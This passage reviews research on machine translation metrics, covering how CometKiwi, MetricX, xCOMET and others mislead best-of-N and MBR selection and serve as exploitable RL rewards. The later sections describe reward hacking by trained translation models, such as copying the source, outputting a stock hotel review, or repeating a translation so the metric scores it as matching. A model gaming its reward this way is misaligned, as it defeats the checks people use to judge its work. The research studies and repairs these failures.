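Two of these studies were very unlikely to find the fault. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) translated with two Qwen3 models and GPT-4o-mini, and used the larger version of CometKiwi to select from up to 30 attempts. Selection improved most metrics in all six translation directions, and the gains began to level off at around 30 attempts. In a variant where the model saw its earlier attempts and tried to improve on them, human annotators also preferred the selected translations to first attempts for accuracy, fluency and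 style. The researchers chose languages with good metric support, such as German, Dutch and Arabic. This makes the gains more credible but excludes the languages where selection is most likely to go wrong.

*Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation* (Tan and Monz, 2025) describes a similar system, entered in WMT25 for Japanese–Chinese. It sampled 512 candidates from the 72B Qwen2.5 model and kept the one with the best average rank under CometKiwi, MetricX-24 and ReMedy. The system came fourth of 41 in the automatic ranking but only between eighth and thirteenth in the human ranking, a gap that may partly reflect metric interference. A model's tendency to slip into Chinese does no harm when the target language is Chinese, as it is here and in two of the six well-resourced pairs in the original experiment.

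The third study found the fault on a large scale. WMT26 had ten language pairs without human references, and Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, tried to build substitutes by selecting the best available machine translation of each document. Seven models, most of them with several different prompts, supplied up to 26 candidates per document. The first selector ranked them with MetricX-24 and the larger CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank. A language identification program then flagged 154 of the 3,277 winners as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, in which the program mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the others came from three target languages:

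| Requested language | Winners in the wrong language, out of 198 | Delivered instead |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 63 | Ukrainian (50), Russian (13) |
| Kazakh | 54 | Mostly Russian (51) |
| Armenian | 14 | Mostly Russian (13) |
| Icelandic | 0 | – |

One of the Kazakh documents is a transcript of film dialogue. Although the prompt named Kazakh at both the start and the end, a fluent Russian candidate scored best on MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET. Its MetricX error score was 1.65, compared with 2.58 for the Kazakh candidate that the team eventually chose.

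This is stronger evidence against the metrics than the Icelandic example, because a usable Kazakh translation was available but was not selected, whereas every alternative in the Icelandic example was gibberish. The problem also affects metrics other than CometKiwi. When the team selected translations with MetricX and used xCOMET only to break near-ties, without checking the language, 162 documents came out in the wrong language.

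The Icelandic experiment sampled one model repeatedly until a rare fault appeared, whereas Kanojia and colleagues combined candidates from different models, some of which failed routinely. HY-MT1.5, a small translation model from Tencent, produced the wrong script for 187 of the 198 Kazakh documents and 188 of the Armenian ones. When the candidates include output from such a model, at least one is almost certain to be in the wrong language, and the formula for independent samples doesn't apply. Two of the strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a usable translation in the requested language almost every time.

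The rate also depended on the prompt. EuroLLM, an open model for European languages, produced the wrong script in 50 documents with the organisers' plain prompt and in about 450 when the prompt asked it to analyse the source before translating. A rate measured with one prompt may therefore be badly wrong for another.

The zero for Icelandic does not contradict Tan and colleagues. Five of the seven models averaged MetricX error scores of around 6 in Icelandic, so the selector usually had decent Icelandic to choose from. This can't fully explain the zero, because several models did equally well in Kazakh. Kanojia and colleagues point out that Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian each have a neighbouring language with far more training data, which a model can fall back on. In Icelandic, Qwen2.5 apparently fell back on Chinese, which is not a neighbouring language but is probably among those the model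 handles best.

Human raters at WMT26 later scored the team's final selections, which the team made after adding a language penalty that removed every flagged document. Selected translations from GPT-5.5 or Gemini averaged 81.4 out of 100, while those from smaller open models averaged 65.2. The source segments in the second group were no harder to translate, since Gemini's own WMT26 entry scored about 82.5 on them. MetricX had rated one of the smaller models, Google's TranslateGemma, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but human raters gave its selected translations an average of only 54.1.

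Selecting among samples from one model improved results for Japanese, but selecting among different models often passed over the best model, even when its output was in the right language. Kanojia and colleagues note that developers may have tuned some of the competing systems on the same families of metrics later used to choose between them.

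## Selecting with one metric and judging with another

The Icelandic experiment left CometKiwi out of the evaluation, which removed the errors that only CometKiwi makes, but the other metrics may share some of its errors. COMET-22 has the same developer and uses the same family of encoders, and all the learned metrics in the evaluation were trained on overlapping sets of WMT ratings. Their rising scores for Icelandic were therefore weaker evidence than rising scores from four independent metrics would have been.

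### Early experiments with MBR

Selecting with a learned metric clearly succeeded at first. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) sampled 1,000 English–German translations of each sentence and applied MBR with several utilities. One was BLEURT, a learned Google metric that compares a hypothesis with a reference and ignores the source. The baseline was beam search, the usual method, which looks for the model's most probable output. Professional translators then marked errors under MQM.

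| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT 0.1 | BLEURT 0.2 | Human error score, 0 best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 23.4 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 25.8 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | 43.9 | 79.0 | 1.661 |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 37.1 | 75.6 | 0.388 |

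MBR with BLEURT 0.1 cut the error score by 23%, although BLEU fell by five points.

The same table contains an early case of metric interference. Both versions of BLEURT score the selected translations above the human translation, which had about a quarter as many error points, even when the selection was made with the other version. Version 0.2 gives 77.1 to the translations chosen with version 0.1, and 75.6 to the human translation. The two versions share a base model and many of their training ratings. Anyone who selected translations with one version and checked them with the other would have concluded that the system was better than a professional translator.

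*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reached a similar result with a wider range of selection methods. Human raters usually scored the selected translations higher than beam search output, but the system with the best learned-metric score was not always the one the raters scored highest.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used the method to look for weaknesses in metrics. If a metric only weakly penalizes some kind of error, selecting translations that score highly should reveal that error. They sampled 100 translations per sentence between German and English and selected among them with BLEU, chrF++ and two early versions of COMET. In one case, COMET selected a translation with the year 1980 when the source had 1970.

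In a manual check, 4.4% of numbers were wrong with BLEU as the utility, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with a version of COMET trained on DA ratings, and 16.6% with one trained on MQM ratings. The researchers then altered single words in a good translation and measured the drop in its average COMET score against the samples. The score fell by an average of 0.037 when they altered a number, 0.068 for a person's name, and 0.232 for an ordinary noun. Retraining COMET with about 61,000 synthetic examples of wrong numbers and names reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

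CometKiwi has a similar weakness. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) found that the metric does not consistently catch errors in long numbers. A researcher who selected with COMET and checked with CometKiwi could easily miss the wrong dates.

### Why shared errors survive a second metric

A simple model shows how much a shared error can inflate the second metric's score. Let *q* be a candidate's true quality. Metric *A* selects and metric *B* judges, and each score contains a shared error *b* and a private error *e*:

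$$A = q + b + e_A, \qquad B = q + b + e_B$$

Suppose that all these terms are independent and normally distributed, and that best-of-N keeps the candidate with the highest *A*. The expected gains over a random candidate then stand in the ratio

$$\Delta A : \Delta B : \Delta q = (\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2) : (\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2) : \sigma_q^2$$

If the three variances are equal, the ratio is 3 : 2 : 1. The second metric correctly shows a smaller gain than the first, but half of the gain it shows is not real. The ratio does not depend on the number of candidates, so a steady rise in *B* as the system samples more does not indicate how much of the rise is real.

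In this model, selection always raises true quality, because the shared error is unrelated to quality. A fluent translation in the wrong language violates that assumption. Its quality for the user is close to zero and its shared error is large, so selection can raise both metrics while lowering quality.

People are better suited than metrics to checking a selection because their mistakes are less alike. According to Hämmerl and colleagues, a 2026 study by Schmidt and colleagues found that human annotators' ratings vary independently around a common rating, while metrics tend to make correlated errors.

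### Human ratings of selected translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) ran the largest human test of this problem in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations per source from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with 17 metrics, using MBR for reference-based metrics and best-of-N for quality estimators. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step.

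Across 14 language pairs, selecting translations with the quality-estimation version of MetricX raised the average xCOMET score from 82.3 to 84.4 and the average for the largest CometKiwi model from 76.8 to 78.3. But chrF fell from 57.2 to 49.3.

The researchers then had raters mark errors in translations of 400 source segments for each of six pairs: English into German, Hindi, Hausa, Swahili and Malayalam, and Chinese into English. Selection with a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse:

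- MetricX with MBR, Chinese–English
- MetricX as a quality estimator, English–Malayalam
- IndicCOMET (a version of COMET for Indian languages) with MBR, English–Malayalam
- AfriCOMET as a quality estimator, English–Swahili

MetricX and xCOMET had nevertheless rated the translations in these cases significantly better than the greedy ones. Two of the four failures came from metrics built for the region's languages. On ordinary African-language translations, the reference-based AfriCOMET's scores agreed with human ratings much better than COMET-22's did, but the Swahili result suggests that regional training is not enough to make a metric safe for selecting translations.

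In one Chinese–English example, MetricX and xCOMET both favored the same mistranslation. In the source, a seller says an order has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR with either metric selected a translation in which the item is not in stock. xCOMET gave it a perfect 1.000, and MetricX also scored it better than the greedy version, but the human rater gave it 11 error points. CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored it below the greedy version, so a wider set of metrics would have helped in this case.

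Combining metrics did help overall. The best method ranked all 128 candidates separately under each metric and kept the one with the best average rank. Its ensemble included MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and four string metrics, but neither CometKiwi nor xCOMET. It had significantly fewer error points than greedy decoding across the six pairs and was the best method in every pair except English–Hindi. For the two pairs with results by type of text, the average error scores were:

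| Text | Greedy | CometKiwi-XXL | MetricX-QE | COMET-22 (MBR) | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.74 | 3.28 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 4.07 | 2.80 | 3.90 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.83 | 2.60 | 2.97 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 4.16 | 3.90 | 3.36 | 3.90 |
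| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.62 | 2.71 | 2.45 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.21 | 2.98 | 2.01 | 1.58 |

CometKiwi-XXL, the largest CometKiwi model, was worse than greedy decoding in all seven rows, though only the social media difference was statistically significant by itself. The ensemble beat greedy decoding in five of the seven.

The model of shared errors helps explain why an ensemble works and where it stops working. Averaging *K* metrics shrinks their private errors but leaves the shared one:

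$$\Delta q \propto \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2/K}}$$

If the variances are equal, selecting with nine metrics produces about 19% more real improvement than selecting with one, and adding any number of metrics beyond nine would add only another 3%. Adding a metric with different errors, such as a string metric, helps more than adding another of the same kind.

It is less clear why a single metric helped in 2021 and not in 2024. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains came from fluency and style. Newer language models already write fluently, so they have less to gain from selection, but metric bias still reduces accuracy. The human ratings for Japanese fit this explanation, since selection with CometKiwi helped the small models much more than the largest one. But Kovacs and colleagues tested only one translation model, and each translation had only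 one rater.

### The size of the distortion

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) named metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* and examined it sentence by sentence. They compared two ways of improving on the greedy output of the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a translation model from Unbabel. One was to use the 70-billion-parameter version, which involves no metric. The other was to sample 20 candidates from the small model and pick one using MBR with COMET-22.

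For English–Chinese, the larger model moved COMET and chrF in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. MBR moved them in opposite directions on about a third of segments. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points. Without interference, people would agree with a COMET difference of that size about 95% of the time.

Other learned metrics were also affected:

| English–Chinese output | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | xCOMET | BLEURT | chrF |
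|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.2 | 81.2 | 87.3 | 72.9 | 43.2 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 38.9 |

Selecting with COMET-22 raised CometKiwi and xCOMET scores but slightly lowered BLEURT scores. In the other three translation directions, every pair of learned metrics agreed. Prompted judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues selected Chinese–English translations with Prometheus 2, an open language model trained to grade text, the Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 but the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

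The team's correction, MintAdjust, estimates the COMET score a translation would have received if COMET had not been used to select it. It trains a random forest (an average of many small decision trees) on greedy output to predict COMET scores from four other metrics, then replaces the inflated COMET scores with these predictions. The team tested it using human ratings from WMT24, where a version of Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR had ranked first in all eleven language pairs on automatic metrics but not with human raters.

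The measure below is soft pairwise accuracy, which compares a metric's ordering of pairs of systems, and the confidence of that ordering, with the raters'. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Every pair included Tower-v2.

| Judge | All rivals | Strong rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, which had selected the output | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
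| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to a different learned metric did not help. COMET-22 judged its own selections at least as accurately as the other three did. MintAdjust's advantage is very small. A variant that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866, but the team found it by trying many variants on the same data. chrF did much worse than the learned metrics, so it can serve as a warning sign but cannot replace them for judging systems this good.

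Researchers are still working on the selection part of the problem. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) applies a matrix technique to it.

### The automatic and human rankings at WMT25

WMT25 allows a larger comparison. Its automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined MetricX-24, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two prompted judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The organisers mixed different kinds of metric to limit the advantage of systems tuned on any one of them. But *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* acknowledges that learned metrics correlate highly with each other and that some entrants had used the judges' prompt as a training signal.

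Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in AutoRank for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Kocmi attributes its lower human ranking to its training, which rewarded high scores from xCOMET and a prompted judge. Other systems also ranked lower with human raters than in AutoRank, and at least some of them had used metrics for training or reranking. The last column below gives Spearman's ρ between AutoRank and the human ranking, calculated from the published scores of the 18 systems that people rated in each language.

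| English into | Human score of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best system with human raters | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 63.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | 0.95 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | 0.77 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 0.63 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | −0.27 |

In Icelandic, the automatic ranking was almost entirely right, but the system it placed first finished more than 14 points behind the best one. The gap was much smaller in Chinese and Italian, where Shy-hunyuan-MT finished within a point of the best system.

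Egyptian Arabic is the most relevant case, because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human raters gave each of the top four systems on AutoRank less than 4 out of 100. The learned metrics were all wrong in the same direction. Shy-hunyuan-MT beat GPT-4.1 by 0.658 to 0.534 on CometKiwi and by 0.388 to 0.265 on xCOMET, and it had a lower MetricX error score, 5.7 against 7.8.

The instructions for both prompted judges named the target language. The five systems that GPT-4.1 scored highest were also the human raters' top five, although one of them was GPT-4.1 itself. Command A did less well and gave its highest score to a system that people rated at 3.2. GPT-4.1's ranking was useful, but it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100, which is too high to signal a problem.

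### MBR and candidates in the wrong language

How well MBR resists Chinese candidates in an Icelandic list depends on the utility. Let *p* be the share of Chinese candidates, and let *U*<sub>zi</sub> be the typical score of a Chinese hypothesis when an Icelandic candidate serves as the reference, with the other combinations named in the same way. A Chinese candidate wins if

$$p\,U_{zz} + (1-p)\,U_{zi} \;>\; p\,U_{iz} + (1-p)\,U_{ii}$$

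With chrF++, the two cross-language scores are close to zero. If the Chinese candidates resemble each other as much as the Icelandic ones do, a Chinese candidate is selected only when more than half the list is Chinese. The threshold is lower when the Icelandic is poor, because nonsense varies more than accurate translation. If the Icelandic candidates score an average of 20 against each other and the Chinese ones 40, the list only has to be more than a third Chinese.

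With COMET, *U*<sub>zi</sub> is far from zero, and MBR can select a lone Chinese candidate if *U*<sub>zi</sub> exceeds *U*<sub>ii</sub>. In the language-swap test, COMET-22 scored Chinese translations above unrelated Russian sentences even with a Russian reference. If incoherent Icelandic candidates score about as badly against each other as unrelated sentences do, MBR would select the Chinese one. This is an inference from a different experiment, in which the references were good translations. A nonsensical reference would probably lower the Chinese score too. No published study seems to have tested MBR on wrong-language candidates in a low-resource language.

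The closest evidence is a control in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment. They added an untranslated copy of the source to the candidates and scored it against the 100 samples, using an early version of COMET for all scoring. The table shows how far each candidate's average score fell below that of a human translation.

| Candidate | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One noun replaced by another | 0.320 | 0.347 |
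| Untranslated copy of the source | 0.593 | 1.449 |
| Unrelated sentence | 1.277 | 1.560 |

In English–German, COMET penalised an untranslated copy almost as heavily as an unrelated sentence. In German–English, the penalty for leaving the entire text in German was less than twice that for one wrong noun. MBR with a learned metric therefore gives some protection against untranslated text, but the amount varies greatly with translation direction, even between two well-resourced languages.

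Copied source text may also be less dangerous than text in a third language. Kocmi reports that CometKiwi-XL gave reference translations an average score of 0.55 and copied sources 0.23. A text with its first half copied and its second half translated scored 0.38, about the same as the translated half alone. The Chinese text in the Icelandic experiment was a real translation, and CometKiwi scored it at 0.80.

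Filtering the candidates with a quality estimator before MBR could remove the protection that chrF++ offers. Suppose that 10 of 1,024 candidates are in Chinese and that CometKiwi ranks those ten highest. If the system keeps the best 16, the Chinese share rises from 1% to 63%, and even a string metric will then favour the Chinese candidates.

String metrics should help more in an ensemble like the one Kovacs and colleagues tested, which for Icelandic would contain five neural metrics and four string metrics. If only one of 128 candidates were in Chinese, and it ranked first on every neural metric and last on every string metric, its average rank would be about 57, too poor to win in most cases. Without the string metrics, its average rank would be 1 and it would be selected.

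Kocmi reports that systems asked for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, often wrote Swahili. When most of the candidate translations are in Swahili, even minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with chrF++ will reject a correct Maasai translation because it is unlike most of the others.

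## Training a translator on a metric's scores

Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, while best-of-N and MBR only select from what it already writes. The model translates a sentence, a metric gives the translation a score, called the *reward*, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring output more likely. After enough updates, the model can produce text that it would almost never have sampled before, including text that the metric badly overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises because of the metric's flaws instead of better translation.

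### Early failures

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, looked for flaws in metrics by further training ordinary translation models to maximise one metric at a time. With BLEURT as the reward, the English–German model began to translate unrelated sentences as the same clumsy hotel review praising the location and staff. Two versions of the review, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. Such a review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". The model's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero.

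The researchers traced these "universal translations" to the many hotel reviews in the English–German training text. The translations are in German, as requested, so a language check would not have caught them. Training on COMET did not cause the same collapse. It lowered BLEU by 15% but raised scores on most of the other learned metrics.

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on scores from COMET-QE-DA, a quality estimator that preceded CometKiwi. The estimator failed on one Chinese heading about drinking whisky, scoring a German translation higher (4.58) than a correct English one (2.84).

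Their training method, RAFT, is best-of-N in a loop. The model writes eight translations of each source, the estimator picks the best, the researchers fine-tune the model on the winners, and the next round starts from the new model. Suppose that a share *p*₀ of the samples has a fault that always wins, and that fine-tuning reproduces the selected output exactly. After *t* rounds, the share *p*<sub>t</sub> satisfies

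$$1-p_t=(1-p_0)^{8^t}$$

so *t* rounds are equivalent to a single selection from 8<sup>t</sup> candidates. A fault that starts at 1% reaches 8% after one round, 47% after two and over 99% after three. Real fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way each time, which delays the rise. In He and colleagues' error curves, wrong-language output stayed rare through the early and middle phases of training and could then surge.

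The worst case was NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model from Meta, in a setting with little parallel data that paired Ukrainian with English and Czech. Its average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6, while its BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. The researchers read the output and found severe wrong-language errors. Llama 2, trained with the same reward on the same languages, improved on both metrics, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

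He and colleagues then rejected any candidate that was in the wrong language or far too long or short for its source. NLLB's scores rose to 79.3 on COMET and 65.9 on BLEURT. BLEURT was a useful check here, even though Yan and colleagues had shown that training can easily exploit it, probably because nothing in this experiment had optimised BLEURT or a similar metric.

### MetricX as the only reward

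Liu and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments on low-resource languages. They wanted to improve translation using only untranslated sentences in 22 languages, so the reward had to come from a quality estimator. They used the reference-free version of MetricX-24 and reversed its sign, so 0 is the best score and −25 the worst. The training data covered 1,016 translation directions with 250 sentences each. Their main model was LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open language model built to translate among more than 100 languages. The model's prompt named the target language, but MetricX's input did not.

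The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares translations of the same source. The model writes eight, and each receives an *advantage*, calculated from its reward *r*<sub>k</sub>:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that seven genuine translations each score −8 and an English rewording of the English source scores −1. The rewording gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If the rewording had scored −7.9, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. GRPO can therefore strongly reinforce a fault that the metric overrates only slightly.

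The researchers tested each version of the model on FLORES-101, a set of sentences that professionals translated into 101 languages. They paired seven of those languages (English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili) with all the others in both directions. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces from a fixed multilingual vocabulary. The xCOMET scores are computed with a reference translation and set to zero when the output is in the wrong language. The table shows both scores for translation out of the seven languages.

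| Reward | Wrong-language output | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

Training on MetricX alone left the model almost unable to translate. Its average xCOMET score for translation into the seven languages, including English, was 0.13 out of 100. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that MetricX cannot identify which language the user requested, but that is probably not the whole explanation. A model that had only switched to English would still have scored well when English was the target, which would have raised the average. Output that repeats or rewords the source would fit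 the result better, because it is wrong for every request, and the researchers mention models that end up repeating the source.

In the paper's examples, MetricX gives good scores to output in the wrong language. One English source explains that the head of the company Ring started it because he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage. When the target language was Chinese, MetricX gave an English rewording an error score of 0.66 out of 25, where lower is better. A Japanese translation got 3.59, and a Chinese version that invents a business attracting customers with doorbells got 3.70. xCOMET also failed in the gymnastics example, where it gave the Korean translation 97.90 out of 100 although the request was for Chinese.

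In a preliminary experiment, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to write a Chinese translation, add a line announcing a Chinese translation, and then write the same text again. Because MetricX and xCOMET both work with or without a reference, they can wrongly treat the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matches perfectly. The gymnastics example mistranslates the names of both organisations, yet it scored 89.97 on xCOMET and had a MetricX error score of 2.91. With MetricX as the only reward, this model repeated its translation in 100% of cases, while the two 8-billion-parameter models never did.

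MetricX-24's own training may have contributed. Juraska and colleagues had included synthetic examples in which the hypothesis was identical to the reference, and gave them all an error score of 0. That score makes sense when a person wrote the reference, but here the translation model supplied it.

### Repairing the reward

The repaired method, WALAR, adds a language check and a measure of how many words the translation covers:

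$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ \text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F_1(x,y') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *y*′ is the translation without any passages that a second program identifies as being in another language. Since MetricX never goes below −25 and *F*₁ is never negative, a translation in the requested language cannot score lower than one in the wrong language.

The penalty works only if the model sometimes gets the language right. If all eight translations are in the wrong language, they all score −25, so none has an advantage and the model learns nothing about which language to use. Liu and colleagues trained only on directions in which the original model scored between 1 and 20 spBLEU, to avoid tasks that were too easy or too hard. That filter also removes many directions in which all eight translations would be in the wrong language. Training without the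 filter lowered spBLEU only slightly, from 18.11 to 17.75.

The researchers calculate *F*₁ by matching words in the source with words in the translation. An embedding model turns each word into a vector that depends on the word's context. A source word and a translated word form a pair if each is similar enough to the other. Precision *P* is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, and recall *R* is the same number divided by the number of words in the source. *F*₁ is again the harmonic mean of *P* and *R*.

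If a 20-word source and its 20-word translation have 16 pairs, *P* and *R* are both 0.8, and the translation earns a bonus of 16 points. If the model pads the translation to 40 words without adding pairs, *P* falls to 0.4 and the bonus to 10.7. Omitting part of the source lowers *R* instead.

Word alignment, used to correct padding and omission, also encouraged mixed-language output. A word copied from the source matches itself very well, so leaving difficult words untranslated can raise *F*₁. GlotLID, the language identification program in the reward, often missed such mixtures in early experiments because it assigns one language to the whole text.

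Liu and colleagues responded by adding MaskLID, a program that looks for passages in a second language. They remove those passages before calculating *F*₁, so copied words no longer count as pairs. Suppose that 15 of the 20 words in a translation with no copying form pairs, for a bonus of 15. Without MaskLID, copying the other five from the source would raise the bonus to 20. With those five removed, precision is 15/15, recall is 15/20 and the bonus is 17.1. Copying still raises the bonus a little in this example, because the five unpaired words no longer lower precision. Copying words that the model could have translated well would lower the bonus.

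The researchers describe running the language check, too, on the text that remains after MaskLID is applied. A half-English translation into Icelandic could then pass the check if MaskLID removed the English, and would lose points mainly through low recall. The researchers do not report how much mixed-language output the final model produces. The 4.44% in the table counts whole translations, and GlotLID, which they used to measure language consistency, is also part of the reward.

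### Did word alignment improve the translations?

The language check alone solved most of the wrong-language problem but left spBLEU at 12.38, below the original model's 15.73. Adding word alignment raised it to 18.11. The learned metrics disagree. xCOMET slightly prefers the version without alignment, and a test of different weights for *F*₁ gave the same conflict. These scores are averages over both directions on separate validation data, with MetricX as an error score:

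| Weight on *F*₁ | spBLEU | MetricX, 0 best | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 5.17 | 73.44 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 5.35 | 71.09 |

Liu and colleagues chose a weight of 20 because it gave the highest spBLEU. They trusted spBLEU more than the neural metrics, partly because training had directly optimised one of the neural metrics. The choice is reasonable, although a weight of 5 gave about 80% of the gain in spBLEU and the best xCOMET score.

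The paper attributes the low spBLEU without alignment to over-translation, meaning output with added content. Average length only partly supports this. The version with just the language check averaged 79 tokens per translation, compared with 62 for the reference, but the original model averaged 83 and still had a higher spBLEU score. The kind of added content may have changed, or the model's wording may have become looser.

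Human raters compared only the original model with the full method. They preferred the full method's translations in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and 51% for English–Kannada, and rated the two equal in another 34% and 39%. The repaired reward therefore improved the translations, but no human evaluation has tested whether word alignment was responsible.

The repair was also incomplete, raising the share of translations from English that were in the requested language only from 90.3% to 92.7%. Some of the remaining failures may be in languages that MetricX doesn't support, which the team left out of training.

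### Copying when the target is English

CometKiwi did better as a reward in an experiment on mathematics. *TAPO* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to translate a problem into English and then solve it in English. The reward for the translation was its score from chrF++, xCOMET or the larger CometKiwi. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a separate judge, scored Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's translations out of 100. The last column averages the scores over ten source languages.

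| Translation reward | German | French | Swahili | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.07 | 85.89 | 7.72 | 17.82 | 67.42 |
| xCOMET | 51.49 | 54.85 | 0.00 | 41.64 | 61.04 |
| CometKiwi | 85.82 | 87.21 | 30.03 | 42.90 | 73.87 |
| chrF++ | 87.47 | 87.11 | 29.29 | 42.37 | 74.64 |

When trained on xCOMET's scores, the model learned to copy the source. Scores fell sharply for Swahili, German, French and Spanish (from 87.30 to 51.52 for Spanish), while Bengali, Japanese and Thai improved. The four languages whose scores fell are the only ones in the test, apart from English, that use the Latin alphabet, and only Swahili was in the training data. The model probably learned to copy Swahili, which it translated very badly, and then did the same with German, French and Spanish. Poor translation alone doesn't explain the copying, because Telugu also started with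 a low score and improved.

Llama 3.2 began with a Swahili score of 50.17 and reached 61.84 when trained with xCOMET, without collapsing. Copying raises the score less when the model's actual translations are better. Similarly, Chinese candidates beat Icelandic ones more easily when the Icelandic is gibberish.

The setup differs from those in which quality estimators failed. The target language was always English, which Qwen writes well, so the model was unlikely to produce fluent text in a third language. It could more easily have copied the source, but Kocmi had found that the larger CometKiwi scores copies far below real translations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that CometKiwi would be a safe reward for translation into Icelandic.

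Huang and colleagues also trained the translation on an advantage that combined the translation score, weighted at 25%, with the correctness of the final answer, weighted at 75%. Both the CometKiwi and xCOMET versions used this mixture, so it can't explain why CometKiwi did better. Rewarding correct answers did little to prevent copying. The xCOMET version solved 45.3% of the Swahili problems, compared with 13.2% for the original model, even though its Swahili translations scored zero. Evidently, it could solve many problems directly from the copied Swahili.

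Another experiment from the same year gives less reason to trust CometKiwi. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before translating between English and Chinese and from German into English. They report that when the reward was only CometKiwi or COMET, BLEU fell rapidly because the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. When they rewarded the sum of BLEU and COMET, both scores improved. Their evidence for the failure is thin, because they give no count of copied text and describe quality as improving under every reward in the caption to the same training curves. Rewarding the sum also requires a reference translation for every training sentence, which most low-resource languages lack.

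### Reports from production systems

A finished commercial translator is less likely to collapse visibly, since its developers would presumably discard a model that translated into the wrong language most of the time. *Hy-MT3*, which presents Tencent's 102-language translation models of late 2026, reports no reward hacking. It also doesn't describe what reward the team used, if any, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that none occurred during development.

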